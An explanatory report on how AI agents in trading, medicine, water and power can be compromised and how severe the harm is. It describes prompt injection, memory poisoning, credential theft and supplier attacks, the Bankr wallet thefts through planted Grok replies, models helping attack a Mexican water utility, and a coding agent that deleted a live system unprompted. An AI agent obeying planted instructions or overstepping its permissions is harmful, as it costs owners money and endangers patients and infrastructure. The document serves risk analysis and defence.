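# Compromised AI agents in trading, medicine, water and power: severity, detection and recovery

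## What a compromised agent is, and what agents are allowed to do in each sector

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which can answer a question about a share, an agent with a brokerage account can buy it. In 2026 a large American broker made such agents available to its ordinary customers. Clinics already use related software to write up visits and suggest treatments, and some water and power companies have begun trying assistants that help staff interpret plant data.

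Whoever gains control of an agent can use whatever it can reach, such as an account, a patient's chart or a pump. The harm depends partly on what the agent may do without asking, how soon somebody notices, and whether anyone can undo the action. A share sale, a drug order and a burnt-out motor differ greatly in how easily they can be undone.

There is little public evidence about compromised agents. Almost all known compromises of deployed agents come from crypto trading, including the thefts at the trading service Bankr. For medicine and utilities, the evidence consists mostly of simulations and of older accidents and attacks that did not involve AI.

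### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. When considering what an attacker can take over, it can be more useful to divide the agent into inputs, instructions, memory, tools and credentials. A brokerage agent, for example, reads prices, news and the customer's holdings. Its instructions include standing rules from the company that runs it and requests from the customer, such as an order to buy $200 of Ford stock. Its memory holds notes from one session to the next. Its tools are the functions that look up a balance or place an order, and its credentials are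 the keys or tokens that prove to the broker's computers that it may use them.

The model receives its owner's instructions, its own notes and a web page it has just fetched as one run of text. Developers label the pieces and train models to give some of them precedence over others, but this training sometimes fails.

An external limit is a restriction that hardware or ordinary software enforces outside the model, so that the model cannot override it. For example, a broker's server might reject every order above $500. Instructions telling the agent never to trade more than $500 are not an external limit, because the model can override them. Designers often leave external limits out, at least in research. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of them with published code. None of the seven enforces a cap on position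 size outside the model, or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set size).

### Compromise and the ways in

An agent is compromised when an outsider controls its instructions, memory, tools or credentials. Feeding false information to an otherwise intact agent so that it acts wrongly is called input manipulation. It does not count as a compromise because anyone can publish a false press release, and an agent misled by one still takes its orders from its owner.

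The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email aimed at an agent that monitors a mailbox. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which prompt injection still works against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

An outsider can also compromise an agent more slowly, by altering its memory. If they use an email or web page to get text into the agent's notes, that text can steer the agent's later sessions long after the email or page is gone.

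An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use its keys to act under its name without tricking the model, and the agent itself may keep working normally. This still counts as a compromise because other systems cannot tell the attacker from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners identify keys that never change and keys shared by several agents as easy targets.

Finally, an attacker can reach an agent through a supplier. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's rights, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

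### Four cases at the edge of the definition

**An agent that obeys a planted instruction** is compromised for as long as it follows that instruction, because an outsider is directing it. This is true even though the software is unchanged and nobody has stolen a password. The compromise may end with the session, but if the agent has copied the instruction into its notes, it lasts until somebody finds the copy.

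**An intact agent that believes a false headline.** Wang and Saxena gave three current models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position in a stock and then a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They also sold everything when given the fake press release that caused Emulex shares to crash in 2000. The investors who sold Emulex that day were wrong, but nobody had taken control of them, and the same seems true of the models.

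A false statement and a planted order can be hard to tell apart, since both reach the agent as text. A workable test is whether the action would have been sensible if the text were true. Selling shares on news of a fraud passes this test, but sending the account's contents to a stranger because a web page contains an instruction to do so fails it, whatever else the page claims. Wang and Saxena also distinguish attacks on information sources from attacks on the agent, but they use "compromised" more loosely, for agents influenced by either kind of attack.

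**Lobstar Wilde**, a crypto-trading bot, gave away all its holdings of one token in February 2026. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its maker, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency Solana and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a coin named after the bot and sent it 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL (Solana's unit of currency) to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment, the bot tried to send him about $300 worth of the new coin but sent all it had, about 52 million coins.

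Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the lost tokens at roughly $250,000, while SolanaFloor values them at about $441,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes but got only around $40,000 because so few people were buying.

Pash says an over-long tool name crashed the bot's session before the software saved its working memory. After the restart, the bot still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of the coins it already owned. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million coins for the new purchase and sent them. Sikder reports that the bot sent exactly 1,000 times the intended number, which a misplaced decimal point would explain equally well. Pash's account is far more detailed, but it relies on his word.

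This fault belongs with accidents, even though the damage was inside the agent, because no outsider controlled the bot's instructions, memory or wallet. The story about the uncle may well be invented, but the bot regularly gave small sums to people who asked, so the story accounts for the $300 at most.

**The Mexican water utility.** Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them attack scripts that the models had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, which included writing a 17,000-line program and revising it repeatedly as parts failed.

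Claude identified a server in the utility's office network that connected the offices to the operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in such equipment before. Claude rated the server a valuable target and ran a large batch of password guesses against its login page. Every guess failed, and Dragos found no further evidence of a breach of the control systems, so nothing suggests that the attacker reached the controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and switch equipment.

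This case is misuse rather than a compromise of an agent, because the attacker was the user instructing Claude and did not take over any agent belonging to the utility. It is good evidence that AI helps attackers find a way from an office network to industrial equipment faster. Dragos says the models found the link within hours but brought no new techniques for attacking industrial systems. The remedies were those for misuse. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise material from the penetrated systems, and that it had banned the accounts.

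### What the distinction changes

Deceiving an agent does not alter the agent itself, so a fresh copy shown the same false headline will make the same sale. The safeguards that help are outside the model: a second source for the news before the agent acts, or a limit on how much it can sell. None of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed combines a check on where a report came from with a search for a second source. If the agent wrote the false headline into its notes, somebody also has to remove it.

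A compromised agent needs much more work because its owner has to find out what the attacker changed. The agent's own account of events may be unreliable, since the attacker may have altered its logs and permissions too.

Suppose an outsider obtains the credentials of an agent that renews prescriptions. Detection time runs from the first harmful renewal to the first well-founded suspicion. Stopping time runs from that suspicion until the agent can do no further harm. The fallback is how people get the work done while the agent is off; here, the clinic's staff renew prescriptions by hand. Restoration returns the agent, its memory and its records to a state people can trust. Repair is separate, and means undoing or compensating for the harm to people, money or equipment.

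An agent can be restored to service even if the damage it caused is never repaired. Lobstar Wilde was soon back on X, offering about $500 worth of coins to anyone who completed its tasks, but there is no indication that the 52 million coins were ever returned. An agent that was deceived may need almost no restoration even when there is a great deal of damage to repair.

### How much agents may do

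An agent's authority is what it may do without a person's approval. The same product can have more or less authority depending on its settings.

| Degree of authority | What the person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Decides, and carries out the decision | Clinical advice tools; utility assistants |
| Acts after approval | Confirms each action before it takes effect | Clinical scribes; Robinhood's agents with confirmation on |
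| Acts within limits | Sets bounds beforehand and looks at results afterwards | Robinhood's agents with confirmation off; Utah's prescription pilot |
| Acts freely | Sets a goal | Lobstar Wilde |

Retail trading has moved fastest. Robinhood, a broker with roughly 29 million customers, began letting technically minded customers connect their own agents in May 2026. In late September, it began offering ready-made agents in its app, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can tell the agent to make a single purchase or run a strategy overnight. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let users connect their own agents, but had not yet gone as far as Robinhood.

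The Information reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood by early July, and Roberts gives more than 150,000 by late September. The sums in them are still small. Robinhood's chief executive said on the 27 October earnings call that customers held over $250 million in these accounts, according to the transcript on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That averages about $1,700 an account, or less if the number of accounts has grown since September, and is under a thousandth of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Roberts also says agents transact nearly 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account, so the count probably includes look-ups and other requests as well as trades.

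The main external limit on the agent is a separate account. At launch, Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the agent could use only the money that the customer deposits there. Customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. However, according to The Information, the agent can analyse holdings across all of a user's Robinhood accounts, so an outsider who controlled it might learn about savings that it cannot use.

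Sources differ on whether users must approve each trade by default. Roberts describes approval as a feature that users can turn on. *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, in the Polish business daily Parkiet, describes it as on by default, with the option of turning it off. The difference matters because many people never change a default. In both accounts, a single setting determines whether the agent can trade without its owner's approval, and no public figure shows how many customers have chosen each option.

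Lobstar Wilde was an agent with very few restrictions. It held its own wallet and could make transfers without anyone's approval. Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. Still, the agent could lose only what was in the wallet.

In medicine, a clinician usually reviews the software's output before it is used. A clinical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment, and the clinician decides whether to follow it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, since a clinician who signs without reading has in practice let the software act alone. Utah openly allows software to renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case, in a pilot the state announced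 in January 2026 with the company Doctronic.

Judging by public accounts, utilities have given agents the least authority. Assistants answer questions, summarise alarms or draft maintenance orders, and operators send the commands. Conventional control software has run pumps automatically for decades, but it follows fixed rules, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but they name no installation, and their scenarios concern office and IT tasks such as purchasing, customer support and software updates.

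Research prototypes are a separate case. None of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena audited can send an order to a market. Their weaknesses matter to the extent that builders copy the designs, which is plausible because the most popular academic design has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. These weaknesses are not evidence about the controls that Robinhood or any other broker has in place.

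### What the six cyber agencies advised

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is a joint guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's page gives the guide's date as 1 May 2026. Its central recommendation is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guide also recommends that they never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping the task altogether.

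The agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out, and the designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Organisations should give agents little autonomy at first, widen it as evaluations justify, and take it back after failures. Agents should have narrow permissions that they cannot change, and short-lived credentials for the most powerful actions. Until security practice matures, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

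Read literally, the low-risk rule would keep agents away from drug orders, pumps and most people's savings. But the same guide recommends that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and a person's sign-off, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. The agencies apparently expect organisations to go further than they recommend. The guide has no legal force, and Robinhood opened its platform to agents 26 days after the guide was published. The platform's separate account and trading caps are consistent with the guide's aims. The option to switch off approval is harder to reconcile with them, unless a $1,700 account counts as low-risk. The guide sets no threshold for low risk. It asks organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it.

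## What makes a compromise severe

The harm from a compromised agent depends on how fast it does damage, how long it goes on, and how much people can put right afterwards. Suppose an agent causes harm at a constant rate r. The harm before anyone stops it is

H = r × (detection time + stopping time)

and the harm that remains after repair is

(1 − ρ)H

where ρ is the share that people can undo or compensate. Say a hijacked trading agent loses $200 a minute. Its owner becomes suspicious after 30 minutes and needs another 10 to cut it off, so H is $8,000. If the owner gets a quarter of that back, $6,000 remains.

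The first formula follows an idea called time-based security. Schwartau, a writer on computer security, measures a network's exposure as the time to detect an intruder plus the time to react. In one of his examples, an alarm goes off after 10 seconds, but the staff need 9 minutes to get the message, reach a keyboard and fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and even an instant alarm would take only 10 seconds off that.

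The second formula is close to one that Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt from bank lending in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They define the severity of a harmful action as its size multiplied by the share that cannot be recovered. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. A further factor, the blast radius, is the number of accounts, records or systems the agent can reach. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative.

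### Where the formula breaks down

The terms are not independent, because an attacker can change several at once. Suppose a firm normally detects 80% of harmful actions in time and can remedy 90% of those. It recovers 72% of the harm, so $28 of every $100 remains. If an attacker doubles the damage to $200 and tampers with the logs so that the firm detects only 40% of harmful actions, $128 remains. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, after the banking term for exposure that grows as a borrower becomes less able to repay. In their simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the factors' averages. An attacker can also lower r on purpose, because small losses may go unnoticed for much longer.

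Physical systems often absorb an error up to some margin and then fail abruptly. If a compromised agent switches off the pump that fills a water tank holding six hours' supply, no customer loses water as long as operators notice within an hour and restart the pump half an hour later. But if the attacker also falsifies the level reading, the operators may find out only when the taps run dry. A constant r overstates the harm in the first case and misses the sudden failure in the second. Schwartau's condition for a secure system, that protection must last longer than detection and reaction together, is a better test here. He had vaults and windows in mind, but a tank also gives operators time to respond, as does the human body, which tolerates a few excessive doses of many drugs before the amount in the blood becomes toxic.

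In coupled systems, the rate of harm, r, grows. For example, one agent's sales lower the price, which leads some other agents to sell too. In a market simulated by Wang and Saxena, 400 such agents deepened a 9.2% fall to 17.3%. If r doubles every ten minutes, after an hour it is 64 times its starting value, and the total harm is about 15 times what the constant-rate formula gives. The growth stops when there is nothing left to sell or no one left to affect, but that may be too late to help.

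Sometimes a single action does all the harm, such as publishing a hospital's patient records, and faster detection does not help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, only making the action impossible brings the risk of catastrophe within an acceptable limit, however good detection and reversal are. The result does not carry over to a series of smaller irreversible harms, because detection can still prevent the later ones. For example, finding a dosing fault after the third patient can still protect later patients.

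Finally, H has different units in different sectors. Two trading losses can be compared directly, but comparing a trading loss with an injury to a patient requires deciding what the injury is worth. Nagaraj and Lee think no such conversion is defensible, and they keep each type of harm separate.

### A minute, a day and a month

This thought experiment applies the same compromise to agents in trading, medicine, water and power. In each case, an outsider has planted in the agent's notes an instruction to do damage whenever it can. The agent acts without approval and has no external limits. For water and power, this assumes more authority than utilities are publicly known to have given any agent.

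| | Unnoticed for a minute | For a day | For a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The account may be empty | Little is left to lose | Matters if the losses are small and steady |
| Hospital | Wrong orders, most not yet carried out | Patients have received wrong treatment | Many more patients, and errors copied between records |
| Waterworks | Usually no effect on customers | Empty tanks, or badly treated water in homes | Illness and worn equipment |
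| Grid | Customers may lose power | A blackout that everyone has noticed | Altered protection settings fail at the next fault |

In trading, the first minute matters most because an agent can sell everything in one order. In 2012 a software fault, not an attack, cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $10 million a minute. A small customer can lose no more than the account balance, so an extra day adds little to the loss. A patient attacker might prefer to spread the losses over a month. If an agent makes ten trades a day and loses 0.2% of the account on each, about a third of the money is gone after 20 trading days, and no single trade looks odd.

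In a hospital, ρ drops sharply between the one-minute and one-day marks. Wang and Saxena estimate that clinical orders take effect within minutes to hours. A pharmacist or nurse can cancel an order before then without harm to the patient, but no one can withdraw a drug that the patient has already absorbed. Subtler errors, such as a dose slightly too low to work, may continue for a month because staff may attribute the result to the illness, and more patients are affected each day.

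Harm from a compromised agent at a waterworks usually takes hours to reach customers, because the system holds stored water and water takes time to travel through the pipes. The critical duration is therefore a day. Operators who detect the compromise within an hour may prevent all harm to customers, but by the next morning it may be too late to prevent any. An exception is closing a large valve too quickly, which can cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe within seconds.

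A grid has much less slack because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. An agent that opens the wrong switches can cut off customers at once, and the extra load on the remaining lines may trip those too. By the end of the day, everyone knows about the outage, so detection is no longer the problem. But if the agent only alters the settings of protective equipment, the change has no effect until a storm or a short circuit. A compromise that lasts a month is then more dangerous than one that lasts a minute, because a fault is more likely to occur during it.

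### Six properties of a sector

Wang and Saxena rate seven fields (trading, healthcare, law, software engineering, crypto, payments and scientific laboratories) on six properties that make a compromise more severe. They give a short reason for each rating, but the ratings are judgements based on published studies and existing deployments, not measurements. Trading is the only field they rate high on all six. They rate healthcare high on irreversibility and stealth, and medium on the other four.

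They do not rate water or power. The last two columns below apply their questions to an agent that can send commands to a plant or a grid. Those columns are inferred from the definitions and are not based on any study.

| Question | Trading | Healthcare | Water (inferred) | Power (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are harmful actions impossible to undo? | High | High | High | High |
| Do outsiders write what the agent reads? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
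| Does harm arrive faster than a person can review it? | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Do the agent's outputs become other actors' inputs? | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Does the harm look like normal variation? | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Does safety rest on the model alone? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The high rating for irreversibility reflects the worst outcomes, such as illness or wrecked machinery, although most commands to a pump or a switch are easy to reverse. Wang and Saxena likewise rate laboratories high because of physical hazards. An agent at a waterworks would read mainly the plant's own sensors, while one on a grid might also read outside market prices and weather forecasts. The rating for outside inputs would rise if either agent also read email. Power gets a low rating on the last question because protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment regardless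 of who sent the command, but this holds only if the agent cannot change the relays' settings.

Five of the properties correspond to parts of the formula. Speed raises r, and coupling makes r grow over time. Stealth lengthens detection time, irreversibility lowers ρ, and a safeguard outside the model caps r or H. Inputs written by outsiders make a compromise more likely but not more severe. An agent that reads only sensors can still do great damage if someone steals its credentials.

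Two of the high ratings for trading are open to question. Wang and Saxena call trading irreversible because an order settles before anyone reviews it. Nagaraj and Lee treat most monetary loss as reversible because it can be compensated later, except in special cases such as irrevocable payments. Both positions are reasonable, but if ρ includes compensation, it is higher for a bad trade than for a fatal dose, and the two "high" ratings don't show that difference.

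The rating for reliance on the model alone is also doubtful. The trading rating is based on the academic designs and their code, which lack enforced limits, while the healthcare rating accounts for dose checks and pharmacists in working hospitals. American brokers must by law block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as Wang and Saxena point out, so a deployed trading agent may deserve a lower rating than a prototype.

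### Whether the sector or the limits matter more

Wang and Saxena conclude from their ratings that whether there is a control the agent cannot argue with matters "more than the domain itself", although the table suggests that severity depends on the sector. Their evidence includes payments and crypto, two fields in which agents move money. Every card payment is subject to transaction limits and fraud checks, while a crypto agent often needs only a signing key to make a final transfer. This comparison gives their conclusion some support, but it does not isolate the effect of limits, because card payments are also easier to reverse.

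Nagaraj and Lee also lean towards this view. They use the same mathematics for trading and clinical triage, and the distinction that matters is between reversible and irreversible harm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI systems may have acted deceptively, puts more weight on where agents work. It describes the move from code and data into infrastructure, finance and physical processes as a key threshold, beyond which the same misbehaviour would do much more harm. But it also ties severity to the tasks and resources that people entrust to agents, which depend partly on the limits set for them.

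Two compromised agents in the same sector can cause very different losses if only one has external limits. Suppose an attacker controls two trading agents, each with a $100,000 account. The first has no external limits and can lose everything within a minute. The broker's server restricts the second to $2,000 of trades a day, so even if every dollar traded is lost, it loses at most $2,000 in a day and $40,000 in 20 trading days. The first agent's maximum loss is 50 times the second's after one day but only 2.5 times after a month, because the daily limit slows the loss without stopping it. Detection therefore still matters, and a cap on total losses would help more than the daily limit alone.

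The same test gives a less clear answer in medicine. Suppose two agents send prescriptions without a clinician's approval, but one sends them through pharmacy software that rejects any dose above a set maximum. If an attacker tells both agents to multiply every dose by ten, the software stops that agent completely. If the attacker tells them to leave out a blood thinner that a patient needs, there is no excessive dose to reject, and the two agents do equal harm. A spending cap works regardless of why the customer is trading, but checking a treatment often requires information about the patient's condition.

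Wang and Saxena's claim therefore holds best where a simple number, such as dollars or pressure, captures most of the possible harm. In those cases, external limits can make one agent far less dangerous than another in the same sector. Where harm depends on context, limits block the crudest attacks, and the sector largely determines how severe the rest are. Even in trading, the design of the limit matters. In their simulation, halting agents that had lost 3% prevented them from deepening a crash, while automatically selling their shares at the same point usually made the price collapse.

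An agent's authority can affect severity more than its sector does. Wang and Saxena rate software only medium for irreversibility, since developers can usually roll back a change. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. This was an accident and not a compromise, but an agent without permission to delete the live system could not have caused it.

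Human approval is a weaker safeguard than such a restriction. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that as agents prove useful, people check their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Wang and Saxena similarly argue that in medicine, someone who approves a hundred correct drafts a day will have trouble spotting the one that an attacker has altered.

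## Trading: direct losses and market crashes

A trading agent that an outsider controls can lose its owner's money. If enough agents sell the same stock within a few minutes, they can also push down its price, and then people who have never used an agent lose money too. The evidence is stronger for direct losses than for crashes. Thieves have taken money through crypto agents, and a failure at an American broker in 2012 shows how much faulty software can lose trading ordinary shares. The only evidence that agents could cause a crash comes from a simulation and from older events that involved no language models.

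### The two thefts at Bankr

Bankr's agent trades and sends cryptocurrency on written instructions, which its users can post publicly on X. Thieves took money from its wallets twice in May 2026, and some reports conflate the two thefts.

In early May, an attacker took 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet that Bankr had set up for xAI's chatbot, Grok. The attacker got Grok to publish a reply that Bankr's agent accepted as an order to pay. An entry in OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at $174,000, which would leave about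 $35,000 missing.

Nothing in Bankr's design produced the 80% recovery. BeInCrypto reports that a group of DRB holders gave a different account from Bankr's, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after the group had obtained his personal details. If that is right, the recovery depended on the thief being easy to identify.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this attack with a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, because one model might pass on instructions planted in another. The rule was lost when the agent was rewritten, and Bankr added a stricter one after the theft.

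On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. The Merkle (2026) puts the loss at at least $170,000, or about $12,000 a wallet. Bankr temporarily locked its systems and promised to reimburse every user.

The cause of this later theft is less certain. The Merkle describes another manipulation of Grok and Bankr's agent, much like the one two weeks before. Its main support is a post by the co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, quoting a reply by Bankr's bot. The bot's account of the theft is weak evidence. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a security auditor's monthly review, instead lists the case among thefts through compromised keys. Both routes would give an outsider control of the agent's wallets, but they need different remedies, because a rule to ignore Grok would not stop someone who already has the keys.

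### Knight Capital and the cost of 45 minutes

The Bankr thefts were small. Knight Capital, a firm that routed investors' share orders to American exchanges, lost far more on 1 August 2012, with no attacker or AI involved.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) traced the failure to an old function in Knight's order router. Knight had stopped using the function but left it in place, and a 2005 code change broke it. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some incoming orders triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

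Knight's losses did not build up evenly at the average rate of about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (The New York Times, 2012) reports that the router's purchases drove up many share prices, and that the losses seem to have come when Knight had to sell the overvalued shares back. Stopping the router therefore did not end the losses. A firm that trades with large sums would face the same problem with a hijacked agent, because after cutting the agent off, it would still own whatever the attacker had bought.

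Knight missed a chance to prevent the episode when nobody acted on 97 emails that an internal system sent staff before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The router received 212 orders and sent out millions, so even a crude comparison would have caught the fault within seconds. Knight's financial limits could not block orders that took the firm as a whole past its capital threshold.

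Most of the trades stood. MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012) reported that the New York Stock Exchange examined unusual trading in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose to $14.76. SEC head Mary Schapiro later said there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's technology mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their stake, and a group of other firms rescued the company.

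So the owner bore nearly all of the lasting damage, while the wider market was disrupted for about an hour. Schapiro partly credited rules adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. In a statement reproduced in *SEC* (2012), a briefing by the law firm CMS, she said that automatic halts in individual stocks had limited the effect.

A customer's agent at Robinhood could not repeat Knight Capital's loss, because it has a separate account, but an agent inside a trading firm might if the firm's checks were as poor as Knight's.

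### How easily outsiders can change an agent's trades

Knight's software failed by accident. Several research groups have tested whether an outsider can make a trading agent go wrong on purpose.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive OpenAI model, and had it trade 15 American stocks. They recorded its order for each stock, planted text in its news, and counted an attack as successful if the order changed in any way. Fabricated financial information changed 62% of decisions, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Two short false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation, changed the order for every stock in every run.

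Prompt injection can do more damage than this study could measure, because its agent could only buy, sell or hold. It had no tool for sending money to anyone, so a planted instruction could not trigger a transfer like the one at Bankr. A successful attack in the study led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 to a trade. If the price then moved 5% the wrong way, the owner would lose about $800. An agent that can transfer funds could lose the full $20,000.

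The results also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but 12% of decisions to buy, since the real indicators already supported buying. More capable models gave only partial protection. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators, but false news reports still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better against false news.

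Many academic designs split the work among several agents so that one might catch another's mistake. *TradingAgents*, the most popular of them, has analysts, traders, risk managers, and researchers who argue for and against a stock. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested attacks on a system with these four roles. The adversary poisons the data or alters some agents' prompts to try to force a particular decision to buy or sell. According to Wang and Saxena, the paper compared four ways of connecting the agents and concluded that none was inherently robust. In Wang and Saxena's own tests, fabricated news changed 74% of decisions when agents debated as equals, but only 9% when they were arranged in a hierarchy. Both findings can be right, because a hierarchy may stop most attacks but not a determined one, and the two studies count success differently.

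Wang and Saxena cite a study by Rizvani and colleagues in which one day of subtly altered headlines cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Another study, AutoRedTrader, reports a success rate of about 27% on Bitcoin data. These studies used different models, attackers and measures, so averaging their figures would mean little. But they show that someone who can only publish text can sometimes determine what an agent trades.

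### The false AP tweet

A false news story can reach thousands of agents at once, while a planted instruction may reach only one. On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index had lost an estimated $136 billion in value, according to Wang and Saxena.

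Prices soon recovered. Most of the $136 billion was a temporary fall in the quoted value of shares that nobody sold. The lasting losses fell on people who sold during those minutes, and whoever bought from them gained.

Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that traded on the headline before anyone had checked it. This was large-scale input manipulation, and it raises the question of whether agents built on language models would react the same way.

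### A simulated market with several hundred agents

Wang and Saxena tried to answer this question in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which also reviewed the 15 academic designs. They measured how three current models behave, then filled an artificial market with agents that behave like them.

For the measurements, the researchers showed each model 108 situations, three times each. In every situation the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes, and the holding was either new or at a 3% loss. Half of the situations included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation over its accounts.

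DeepSeek's and Google's models sold all or nearly all their shares every time they saw the headline, and OpenAI's did so 77% of the time. Without a headline, the models differed much more. OpenAI's never traded. DeepSeek's sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was at a loss. Google's often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its holding was already at a loss.

The artificial market has one stock, worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price changes according to

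change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of a single share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile, because real markets also become harder to trade in at such times. The market also contains "value traders", who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

Steady selling pushes the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as others are selling. With these numbers, selling 200 shares a second pushes the price to about $2.50 below $100. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares at that rate over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%.

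Wang and Saxena then added up to 800 agents. Each holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, because that is roughly how long *TradingAgents* takes. The agents' starting times are spread over those four minutes. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. A run counts as a crash if the price falls at least 5% below $100.

The fake headline appears after ten minutes. Without agents, it lowered the price by only 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, the share of runs that ended in a crash rose from 2% with 100 agents to 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results.

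The price fell 9.6% on average, mostly because the agents sold so quickly. The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares in total and sold nearly all of them in four minutes. When a seller took ten minutes to sell the same number, the price fell 2.6%. If the agents' sales had been perfectly smooth, the value traders would have limited the fall to about 6%, even at the faster speed. But each agent sold 300 shares in one order, some orders arrived close together by chance, and each order moved the price further once the market had become volatile.

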